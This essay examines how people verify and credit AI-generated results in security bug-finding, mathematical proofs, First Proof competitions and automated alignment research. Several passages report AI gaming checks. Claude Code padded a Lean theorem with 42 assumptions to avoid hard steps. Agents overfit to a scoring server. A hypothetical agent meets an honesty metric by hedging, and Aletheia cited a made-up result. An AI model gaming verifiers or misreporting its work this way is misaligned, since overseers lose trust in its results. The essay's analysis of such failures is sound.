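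A system with a verifier of this kind can work alone for a long time because the verifier shows at once whether an attempt has failed, and often why. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026) describes a project that sent 220 statements to Aristotle, an automated prover for Lean. Aristotle proved 111 of them, disproved 28 and returned 66 proofs with gaps. The other 15 attempts failed. Nobody had to read the 111 proofs to know they were valid. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), another such system, LeanMarathon, turned seven theorems from two papers into Lean proofs with no gaps, in three runs that its developers call autonomous.

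Many security flaws produce nothing that a detector could pick up. Anthropic reports that Claude found one in Rocket.Chat, a messaging program, that let an attacker bypass the login and gain an administrator's permissions. A program with this kind of flaw, which programmers call a logic flaw, may never touch forbidden memory. Its code runs exactly as written and is wrong only because it lets in people the developers meant to keep out. Someone can write a test for a particular logic flaw, as XBOW did with its validators, but must first decide what the software should never allow.

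Informal proofs lack an automatic check because mathematicians write "it follows easily that" and leave readers to supply the missing steps. A proof checker can't confirm those steps until a person or a model has translated them into a formal language, and the translation can go wrong.

Another model can read a bug report or a proof written in ordinary English, and it costs little to run. But it may make the same mistakes as the model it is checking. In AISLE's tests, several models confidently reported flaws in code that was already fixed. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, cited by Ding and colleagues, found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work.

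Experts can judge things that neither a detector nor a proof checker covers, such as whether a flaw matters or whether somebody published the same idea decades ago, but they are slow and expensive. Laboratory experiments still need experts to interpret the measurements. Critics of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, for example, questioned how it had identified the compounds it made.

### Why a good filter can leave mostly false reports

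Suppose a system produces 1,000 candidate reports, of which 20 (2%) describe real flaws. A second model then filters them, keeping 90% of the real reports and only 5% of the 980 false ones. That leaves 18 real reports and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of the remaining reports are real.

The filter still helps a lot, because a reviewer reads 67 reports instead of 1,000 and misses only two real flaws. But if a developer skipped the reviewer and sent all 67 to the software's maintainers, nearly three quarters of those reports would be wrong.

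Making the filter better at recognising real flaws would barely change this. If it kept all 20 real reports and still passed 5% of the false ones, 29% of the reports left would be true. Lowering the pass rate for false reports helps much more. At 0.1%, about one false report survives alongside the 18 real ones, so about 95% of those left are true. A memory-error detector can reach a rate this low because an imaginary flaw doesn't make a program write to forbidden memory.

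A second filter with the original error rates would also help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. About 16 real reports and two or three false ones would then pass both filters, so 87% of the accepted reports would be real. If the second filter is the same model with a slightly different prompt, it may accept the same 49 false reports for the same reasons.

### Ten attempts at one problem

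Developers often let a system try a problem many times. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, independent of the others, ten attempts include at least one success about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Someone who can't tell which of the ten attempts succeeded gains nothing from the extra attempts, because picking one at random still gives her a 20% chance of a correct answer. With a perfect verifier, she has an 89% chance. If she uses a filter that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, and picks at random from the answers it accepts, she is right about 75% of the time. The share of such problems that the same model solves therefore depends on how well someone or something can select from its output.

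Attempts at one problem are rarely independent. A model that misreads a question may misread it on every attempt, leaving no correct answer for a verifier to find.

Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD were worth paying for because the few that worked could be identified by a crash. If the runs had produced informal proofs instead, a mathematician would have had to spend a long time reading through them to find the correct ones.

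### What happened to Anthropic's findings

Automatic checking can work well. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla 112 reports of bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all 112 were real. They also compared the model's severity ratings with those of expert contractors, who reviewed 198 reports by hand and gave exactly the same rating in 89% of cases. No detector can settle how severe a flaw is, because that depends partly on how people use the software, so this comparison is better evidence about the model's own judgement than the Firefox result is.

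By 2 November 2026, the programme had grown much larger, and Anthropic published these totals for all its Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Patched | 629 |

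The firms reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write the report for the maintainer. They had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) attributed the backlog to the company's limited "human capacity to validate" findings. For the 3,225 flaws that Anthropic reported without outside review, the maintainers had to do much of the checking themselves.

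The firms confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed, but that rate may not hold for all candidates, because Anthropic prioritizes findings that look critical or highly severe and the reviewed ones are therefore not a random sample. The definition of "confirmed" is also generous. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the term includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because the affected code is hard to reach.

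The confirmation rate has risen, though not necessarily because the models improved. On 26 August, the firms had confirmed 4,576 of 5,008 findings, or 91%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). By November, the number confirmed had risen by 1,433 but the number reviewed had risen by only 1,368, so some of the earlier findings must have changed status or dropped out of the count.

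VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions how the rate treats duplicates and withdrawn findings. VulnCheck, a security company, counted about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. Anthropic had lowered three of its totals in November, including the number of flaws reported, after discovering that many reports duplicated its other findings.

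### The load on maintainers

A maintainer who receives a report has to understand it, decide whether it describes a vulnerability, and write and release a fix. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported, about 6%. By November, the share was 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were badly short of time, and some asked it to slow down.

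OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, began in October. VulnCheck argues that it shifts the work of validating reports to maintainers, and reports that curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Some of the 19 may still describe ordinary bugs worth fixing, but the maintainers had to read all 34 to find the other 15.

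In January 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities. He did so because the payments encouraged people to send in reports they hadn't checked, many of them written by AI. In 2025, only about one report in twenty described a real vulnerability. A person could produce a plausible report in minutes with a chatbot, while members of a small team might spend hours showing that it was wrong.

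Anthropic says that the quality of AI reports has since improved greatly, and the severity ratings and the firms' reviews support this for its own findings. But better reports can mean more work for maintainers, who can quickly dismiss a report that makes no sense but have to patch a real flaw.

### How 700 Erdős problems became a few solutions

In mathematics, the most detailed public account of this kind of sorting comes from Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They gave Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, 700 problems that the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, so no proof checker could settle which were right. The grading took three rounds:

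| Who graded | What remained afterwards |
|---|---|
| Aletheia's own verifier, a language model | 212 answers |
| Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the problem's field | 27 answers |
| Experts | 13 answers |

The graders reached a clear verdict on 200 of the 212 answers that the model's verifier had passed. Of these, 137 were flawed and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 were meaningful. The other 50 relied on a possible reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. A proof checker might not have removed these, because their reasoning was valid.

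Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. Aletheia identified the existing solution in five cases and produced its own in the other three. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397, for example, had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team.

That left five solutions that seemed new, two to whole problems and three to parts of problems. Without problem 935, the rediscovery, the total is four, the number *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* gives.

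Searching the literature was the hardest part of the grading. An earlier solution may use different terminology or appear as a remark in a paper about something else. Feng, Trinh and colleagues also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without citing the source. They conclude that the problems had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty.

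Problem 75 shows how much a reviewer may have to do. It asks whether a certain kind of infinite network exists. Aletheia worked on a version that had lost a condition in transcription, a limit on the network's size, and its answer used a network too large for the correct version. The mathematicians noticed the missing condition and found that a 1982 paper, which Aletheia had not cited, already contained essentially the same solution. They also found an invalid step, repaired it by adding an assumption, and deleted a reference to a result that Aletheia had made up.

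The study doesn't give a success rate for Aletheia's proofs. Dividing 13 by 700 would count existing solutions that the system only located. It would also miss any correct answers that the model's verifier rejected, since people graded only the answers that passed.

More recent systems also automate the choice of problems. *Bolzano* (2026) describes one that extracts open questions from research papers and tries to answer them without human guidance on individual questions. Its developers ran 3,800 attempts across four experiments and still treat human assessment as a necessary last step.

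### What people check in a machine-checked proof

A proof checker guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't determine whether that statement means what its author intended, or which of two valid proofs is better.

Ilin wanted to prove that a charged plasma in a steady state must take a particular simple form. One model wrote an informal proof, which he checked by hand and found correct. Claude Code then translated the proof into Lean. Ilin wrote none of the code, but he sent 229 prompts and spent about 50 hours over ten days supervising the translation.

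When Claude Code reached a step that was hard to prove, it tended to add the step to the theorem's assumptions. Lean accepted the result because a theorem with extra assumptions can still be valid. By the fourth day, the main theorem had 42 assumptions, most of which the proof was supposed to establish. At the extreme, a system could use this method to prove anything by assuming the conclusion. Ilin repeatedly told Claude Code to leave such steps openly unproved instead, and the final theorem has 12 assumptions.

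He also had the model act as a hostile reviewer, and it found false and unnecessary assumptions. A human expert still found a mistake in one of the definitions after the project was finished. Other experts suggested proving that at least one physical situation satisfies all 12 assumptions, because otherwise the theorem would be valid but wouldn't apply to anything.

Lean users have learned to look for such problems. On a Lean discussion forum, Rute (2025) warned that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. He added that an AI could exploit quirks of the software to make a false proof look sound, though he said this had been rare. In another exchange on the forum, Chou asked how Poiroux's team knew that its formal statements matched the original mathematics, and Poiroux replied that people had checked the critical ones by hand (Poiroux and Chou, 2025).

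Some of this checking can be automatic. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of open problems written in Lean, includes easy variants that help expose bad translations. If a prover disproves a case that mathematicians know to be true, somebody has probably mistranslated the problem. But a person still has to know which cases should be easy.

### The Yang–Mills committee

In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use the theory to describe the strong nuclear force, and the proof shows that a form of it without matter is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof had already been checked by computer in Lean, but a committee of five, chaired by the physicist David Gross, then spent several weeks examining it.

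Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, but the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues said they were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal proof with the informal one.

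The committee found that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. For example, someone might announce a proof that there is a prime number between 100 and 110, when the formal theorem states only that there is an odd number in that range and the proof constructs 103. The proof is valid, but the theorem doesn't establish that 103 is prime, even though it is. Someone has to notice the gap and check. The committee similarly wrote stronger tests of its own, which the submission passed.

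The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean can list the formal results a proof depends on, but it doesn't record who first had the idea. Developers often neglect this kind of check. Only 38% of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined had a reported method for checking whether a result was new.

Some people objected that the committee withheld the proof while it worked. Douglas and colleagues defended a short, fixed delay, but they accepted that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. On 25 November, they released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed, with a list of the problems they already knew of.

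### Measuring what reviewers change

Review is a formality if the results would have been much the same without it. Developers can measure this by counting how often reviewers reject an output or change it. The cases above differ enormously:

| Reviewers | Outputs reviewed | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Security firms checking Anthropic's findings | 6,376 | 367 (6%) |
| curl's maintainers checking OSS Scanner reports | 34 | 19 (56%) |
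| Mathematicians checking Aletheia's answers | 200 | 187 (94%) |

The figures show how much each set of reviewers contributed, but they don't show that Claude is better at security than Aletheia is at mathematics, because the reviewers applied different standards. The security firms asked whether a bug was real, curl's maintainers asked whether it counted as a vulnerability in curl, and the mathematicians asked whether an answer was both correct and meaningful.

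If the security firms had approved everything they received, maintainers would have had a slightly worse list of flaws. The firms' verdicts added little, though their written reports may have saved maintainers a good deal of time. If the mathematicians had approved everything, they would have announced 200 solutions, of which only 13 were good, without knowing which. Picking out those 13 was part of the discovery, even though Aletheia wrote the proofs.

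Counting rejections misses some of what reviewers do. The mathematicians who repaired the argument for problem 75 contributed to the proof itself. The Yang–Mills committee rejected nothing in its first review, but its tests established that the theorem was about the right theory. A useful record would include how many outputs reviewers corrected and what kinds of corrections they made, since repairing an invalid step is a very different contribution from fixing a spelling mistake.

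A low rejection rate can also mean that the reviewers weren't paying attention. A developer could test for this by slipping some reports it knows are false into the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject. If they approve most of the planted reports, a 6% rejection rate is very weak evidence of how often the system is right.

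## Who chose the question in mathematics and science

Somebody has to find a question worth answering before reviewers have any answers to check. Paul Erdős left behind the 700 problems that Aletheia tried. In mathematics, choosing a question sets both the objective, such as proving or disproving something, and the target, which is the particular statement. By the 1980s, researchers were already arguing about whether a machine can make a discovery when people have chosen the question.

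### Two early discovery programs

Douglas Lenat designed AM, the subject of his 1976 doctoral thesis, to choose its own questions. He gave it about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules of thumb for forming new concepts, looking for patterns and judging which topics were interesting. AM worked on whichever task it currently rated highest. It couldn't prove anything, but it reached the natural numbers, then multiplication and, without being asked about them, prime numbers. It eventually conjectured that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, an idea that dates from 1742.

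Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology*, found discrepancies between Lenat's claims for his program AM and how it seemed to work. Some of its rules, including some that helped it reach the concept of number, looked so specialised that Lenat might have written them with a particular discovery in mind. If so, he had supplied some of the questions in advance. Lenat and Brown explained AM's results differently the same year, in *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work*. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and small changes to such programs often produce meaningful mathematics. On that account, a person had made good questions easy to find by choosing Lisp.

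The BACON programs, by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues, looked for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rose together, BACON considered their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it considered their product. It stopped when it found something constant. Given each planet's distance from the sun (D) and the time it takes to go round (P), these rules lead to Kepler's third law:

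| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so BACON tries D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. That product rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies it by D/P and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

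In *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992), Chalmers, French and Hofstadter objected that people had given BACON exactly the variables it needed. Kepler had spent years working out what to compare.

Simon replied that BACON modelled only one part of discovery, and that scientists often start from data somebody else collected. He and Yulin Qin gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what they measured, and four found Kepler's law by searching much as BACON did. Simon concluded that this part of discovery needs no special creative process. But the experiment also supports his critics, because if ordinary people can find the law once they have the right two columns, much of Kepler's achievement must have been in getting to those columns. Simon thought programs could handle the other parts too. He and Deepak Kulkarni built one, KEKADA, that chose its next experiment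 and followed up surprising results.

Later projects divided the work similarly. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes how DeepMind trained a neural network in 2021 to predict one property of a knot from others. The network's success pointed to a connection that mathematicians had missed, which they then proved. As with BACON, people had decided which properties to include.

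### Ten questions from working mathematicians

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), an experiment using ten questions they had chosen from their own research. They had already answered each one with a proof of roughly five pages or less but had never made the answers public, so no system could look them up. They put encrypted answers online and gave everyone about a week, until 13 February, to try the questions.

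The mathematicians had tested about 20 questions on the leading models beforehand, and they kept a question only if no model had found an existing answer they didn't know about. They gave each system a single attempt, and the best public systems struggled with many of the questions. The mathematicians expected that they could have gotten better answers by talking with the systems.

The project's rule on autonomy excluded that kind of coaxing. An AI system "should not rely on human input for any mathematical idea or content". It also could not have human help in isolating the core of the problem, the mathematical equivalent of localisation. People could still choose the question, just as Carlini could choose FreeBSD under Anthropic's definition.

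Abouzaid and colleagues said that this left out much of research. In their view, most of the important work is figuring out the question and developing a framework for answering it. They cite the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved only after William Thurston had found a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had invented a way to describe how they change. But the same example can support the opposite view, because Poincaré had posed the question about a century earlier and nobody thinks the proof is any less Perelman's for that.

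### What the rule left unclear

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, describe two situations that the rule did not clearly settle.

One case was a request for clarification, in which a reviewer asks the AI to explain a technical step and the AI responds with a more rigorous argument. Peer reviewers often make such requests. The team thought the result might still count as autonomous if the whole exchange was public and observers agreed that the reviewer had supplied no mathematics. But for problems this hard, only an expert would know which step to ask about.

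The other was a human choosing among attempts. The rules did not seem to forbid an expert from picking the best of several answers, though this could greatly improve a score without the AI being more capable.

The team pasted in the problems unchanged, passed the answers through a fixed checking prompt and never asked the model to clarify or explain anything. Some human choice remained, because they ran two versions of Aletheia, built on different base models, and chose one preferred answer for each problem. They admit that this choice drew on their own expertise.

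| Problem | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No answer | No answer |

Agent A was therefore right on four problems and Agent B on five, while the preferred answers were right on six. Choosing between the agents at random would have given 4.5 correct answers on average. Human choice added one problem to the better agent's score, so most of the result did not depend on it. Problem 8 remains debatable because the experts broadly agreed about the mathematics but not about whether the sketchy parts needed more than minor revisions.

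OpenAI's staff were more involved in their entry. OpenAI says in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it ran a model still in training on all ten problems, with "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After expert feedback, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking and formatting, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts.

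So OpenAI did both of the things the Aletheia team had found ambiguous. Its suggestions about strategy are harder to reconcile with the rule. The model had produced the strategies, but somebody had to judge which were worth pursuing, and that is a mathematical judgement. The company acknowledged that the work was a "fast sprint", less clean than a controlled evaluation. It thought five of its proofs, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, were probably correct, and it withdrew its early confidence in a sixth.

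If both companies are right about their own answers, their entries together solved eight of the ten problems. Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact* puts the total for all entrants at six or more, and reports that the organisers sometimes couldn't tell how much the AI had done by itself and how much mathematicians had guided it.

### Later rounds

For the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, required each entrant to supply code that took in ten problems and returned answers within 24 hours, without further interaction. About 30 specialists graded the answers without knowing which system had produced them. The organisers describe the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second.

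The third round, in October 2026, used much the same rules but deducted marks for wrong answers. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil, an academic team's scaffold that calls several companies' models, solved nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the other scores as four for MerLean, three for Anthropic's Siege and zero for Humanize, which used a model anyone can download.

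| Round | Who ran the systems | Best single entry | Problems solved by at least one entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Entrants | 6, with people choosing between two agents | At least 6 |
| June 2026 | Organisers | 6 or 7 | 7 |
| October 2026 | Organisers | 9 | 10 |

The figure for the best entry in June comes from *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026). The problems were different each time, so the table isn't a precise measure of progress, but it does show that the high scores no longer depend on human help after the request.

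Siege submitted answers to only five of the ten problems. Declining a question that it probably can't answer is a limited way to choose questions, and the deductions for wrong answers rewarded doing so. But First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) makes clear that mathematicians still chose all ten problems. Every system also had the information that somebody had already solved them.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) presents claims about AI's mathematical ability as a template, with blanks for the cost, the level of human supervision, the kind of task and the success rate. In the later rounds, the claims are about work with almost no human supervision, and the task is proving, or sometimes disproving, a statement that someone else has already formulated.

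### How much a question can give away

Some questions contain much more of the eventual discovery than others. The second round is useful here because each contributor described in writing, before any testing, what was new and difficult in the problem.

Sucharit Sarkar asked whether a certain geometric object, built from cells of different dimensions, can always shrink to a point. He wrote that the definition of the object was the new part, and that anyone who understood it could work out the object's properties fairly easily. He and his collaborators had spent two or three hours trying to prove one of those properties before they looked for a counterexample, which they found immediately. A system that answered his question would have done a few hours of their work, but they would still have supplied the new idea.

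Richard Schwartz's problem was a variant of one that had been open for almost 50 years. It concerns how short a strip of paper can be, relative to its width, and still form a Möbius band when its ends are joined. Schwartz had already solved the original. He thought a good graduate student who knew his solution could handle the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might need years. Three of the four systems solved it by adapting his published proof.

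The wording of a question can also reveal the answer. Schwartz asked for a proof that a particular number was the limit, so no system had to discover the number. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang left the answer to their question open, and listed three steps in solving it, the first of which was realising that the answer was yes. Another question also left the answer open, and the system called Momus tried to prove the wrong one. One question in the original February set named the numerical method to use and asked how to apply it.

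Anyone who read the rules also knew that every question had an answer with a short proof, whereas a researcher working on an open problem may spend years on a statement that is false, or true but too hard to prove.

### The eigenweights paper

Google DeepMind's researchers rated the eigenweights paper as essentially autonomous on their scale of human and AI contributions. The paper addressed an open question about eigenweights, which are constants in a formula that connects a kind of volume in arithmetic geometry with a function from number theory. The mathematicians Feng, Yun and Zhang had calculated some examples but couldn't find a general formula for them.

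Feng, Trinh and colleagues say that the project began almost by accident. One of Google DeepMind's internal tests included a problem about a family of eigenweights for which the three mathematicians already knew the answer. Early models failed, but a later one found a solution that the mathematicians liked better than their own, and they replaced the proofs in their paper with it. This encouraged the team to ask Aletheia to calculate eigenweights in general. It succeeded without human intervention, using techniques from algebraic combinatorics, a field the three mathematicians did not know well. It also settled several questions they had left open.

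People noticed that these constants mattered and that a general formula was missing. They also chose to ask just after a model had solved a special case, which gave them good reason to expect success. Aletheia found both the method and the answer. This is stronger evidence of autonomous problem-solving than First Proof's questions can provide, because nobody could have phrased the request with the solution in mind. It isn't better evidence about choosing questions, because Aletheia didn't choose this one.

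### Famous problems and long lists

Choosing a famous problem takes no mathematical insight. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an employee with no training in mathematics had told an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 says that certain points of a function, called zeros, all lie on one line. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) recount in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that the employee left every mathematical choice to the model. The model didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that more than 66% of the zeros lie on the line, up from about 42% in the previous best result.

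The employee contributed almost nothing to the mathematics. Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and ended up with a more tractable question than the one it was given, although mathematicians had long been trying to raise that percentage. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* records that in November Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude and released in Lean. It would be odd to give whoever picked the problem part of the credit for either proof.

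Choosing when to attempt a problem can take more knowledge. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had spent 88 hours proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the same result with AI tools for about a year, and had posted proofs for two related sets of equations the day before the announcement. Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says it investigated and ruled out any influence from the prompts he had typed into its programming agent.

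OpenAI's statement, as Gusev and Bernal Neira report it, covers his prompts but not word of mouth. If the company did hear of the pair's progress, the news could have helped even if it contained no mathematics, because a problem on which people have just begun to make progress is a much better use of computing time than one on which they haven't.

With enough computing time, a developer can try every problem instead of judging in advance which ones are ready. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model, or about 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results. For the other 362, outsiders can't tell whether the model received a hint along with the question.

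Trying every problem doesn't show which ones are worth solving. Leech and colleagues report that the results include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems compiled that ranking, and mathematicians might not have chosen the same 500. A list of open problems also can't include a question that nobody has thought of yet.

### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

In laboratory science, it can be harder to tell where a question came from. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Bacteria use CRISPR systems to recognise and cut the DNA of invading viruses, and biologists have adapted them to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

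Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed how independent the discovery was. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Rodríguez Mestre called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude while using it in their research. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

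Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. If both statements are true, the Copenhagen team's work did not reach the agents through training, and Anthropic's biologists did not read it in the team's chats.

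Neither statement addresses the explanation Mestre preferred. Suppose a biologist had told the agents to look in viral DNA for repeated sequences beside a particular family of enzymes. The agents would still have had to search an enormous amount of data, but the biologist would have supplied much of the idea. If she had asked only for anything unusual, the agents would have had to decide what counted as unusual and which oddities to pursue. Either way, the figures would be 950 agents and 21 hours.

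The resemblance between the two findings doesn't settle the matter either, because biologists search many of the same public databases and two groups can easily find the same pattern. The most useful evidence would be the original instructions, any later messages from staff and a list of the other candidates the agents found. If staff picked this system from hundreds of candidates because they recognised its importance, they contributed to the discovery even if their instructions were vague.

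### Testing whether a system can choose good questions

A direct test would compare an AI system's questions with specialists' questions on the same subject. Other specialists would judge them all without knowing where each came from. Nobody should pick the system's best questions beforehand, or the test would partly measure that person's taste. Some researchers should also try to answer the questions, because an attractive question can yield nothing useful.

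Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran a test like this in computer science. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, they recruited more than 100 specialists in natural language processing to write research ideas and to review ideas blind. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the specialists' ideas and slightly less feasible. A follow-up in 2025, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas assigned at random, each working for more than 100 hours. When blind reviewers judged the finished projects, scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

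These results suggest that AI-generated questions seem better at first than they turn out to be. They are weak evidence of what current systems can do, because the model is now more than two years old and people had chosen the broad topics. But a new test should include the second stage, since the first stage alone would have given the opposite impression.

In mathematics, the evidence is less direct. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they had no concrete proposals for measuring whether AI systems can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Yang Ding, 2026) compared AI accounts of results on 11 problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. Ding trained software to recognise the vocabulary of papers that pose open problems, then scored each text with it. The AI accounts scored 1.09 standard deviations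 lower than the human papers, so they seem to focus less on raising further questions. A system might write this way because its developers asked only for a solution. The score also doesn't measure whether a question is any good.

Another approach is to see whether mathematicians work on a machine's questions. In the 1980s, Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote Graffiti, a program that made conjectures about networks, and circulated a list of them. One conjecture was that the average distance between points in a connected network is never more than the size of the largest set of points with no direct links between them. Fan Chung proved it in 1988. Mathematicians therefore found at least some of the program's questions worth their time, though Fajtlowicz had decided which ones they saw.

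Gusev and Bernal Neira have come closest to letting current systems choose their own questions. They gave groups of agents a scope ranging from a single topic to a whole field, access to the literature, and an instruction to make "real, correct, useful progress" without stopping. They supplied no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and proposed experiments in a sixth.

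The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part of the output they checked, but they estimated that a full review would take them months, and they don't claim that all of the output is new. Much of it looked to them like the small advances that make up most scientists' work. They had no human questions to compare it with, but they have released the unedited output. Other researchers could draw a random sample of the questions the agents chose, mix them with questions from people in the same fields, and ask specialists to judge them blind.

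## Automated AI research when people set the metric

AI companies now use agents to improve other AI models, and often give the agents a score to raise. Suppose a company wants a more honest model. Its staff write a test that counts false statements, and an agent spends a week trying to lower the count. It thinks of a training method, runs the experiments and cuts the count by 90%. The staff then discover that the model answers "I'm not sure" to almost every question, so they still need a better test even though the agent did what they asked.

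Whether this agent automated the research depends on whether writing the test counts as research. A higher score is useful only if the test measures what people wanted, whereas a proof settles a statement no matter who chose it. The definition also matters in practice because the leading AI companies have published safety measures that they link to AI's ability to automate or speed up their research.

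### Nine agents and one score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weaker model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the technical account in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*.

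The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. A method that gets the strong model to 70% using only the weak model's answers recovers half the gap and scores 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days. They proposed methods, wrote code, trained small models and shared their findings on a forum, while a server scored their predictions. The agents worked a combined 800 hours and cost about $18,000 in total.

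The agents had more time than the people. Two people working eight-hour days for seven days would put in 112 hours. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, which allowed them to tune their methods to the test. Even so, 0.97 is a very large improvement on 0.23.

People had chosen the problem, the models, the data and the score. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because success had a single objective measure. The researchers gave each agent a different, intentionally vague starting direction, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, but still scored almost three times as high as the people.

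In trial runs, the agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps or when the agents started from a list of specific ideas written by Claude. During setup, the researchers seem to have helped most by giving the agents a few words that sent them in different directions.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

The researchers then tried the agents' two best methods on new kinds of data. The first scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human result. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the strong model worse at coding.

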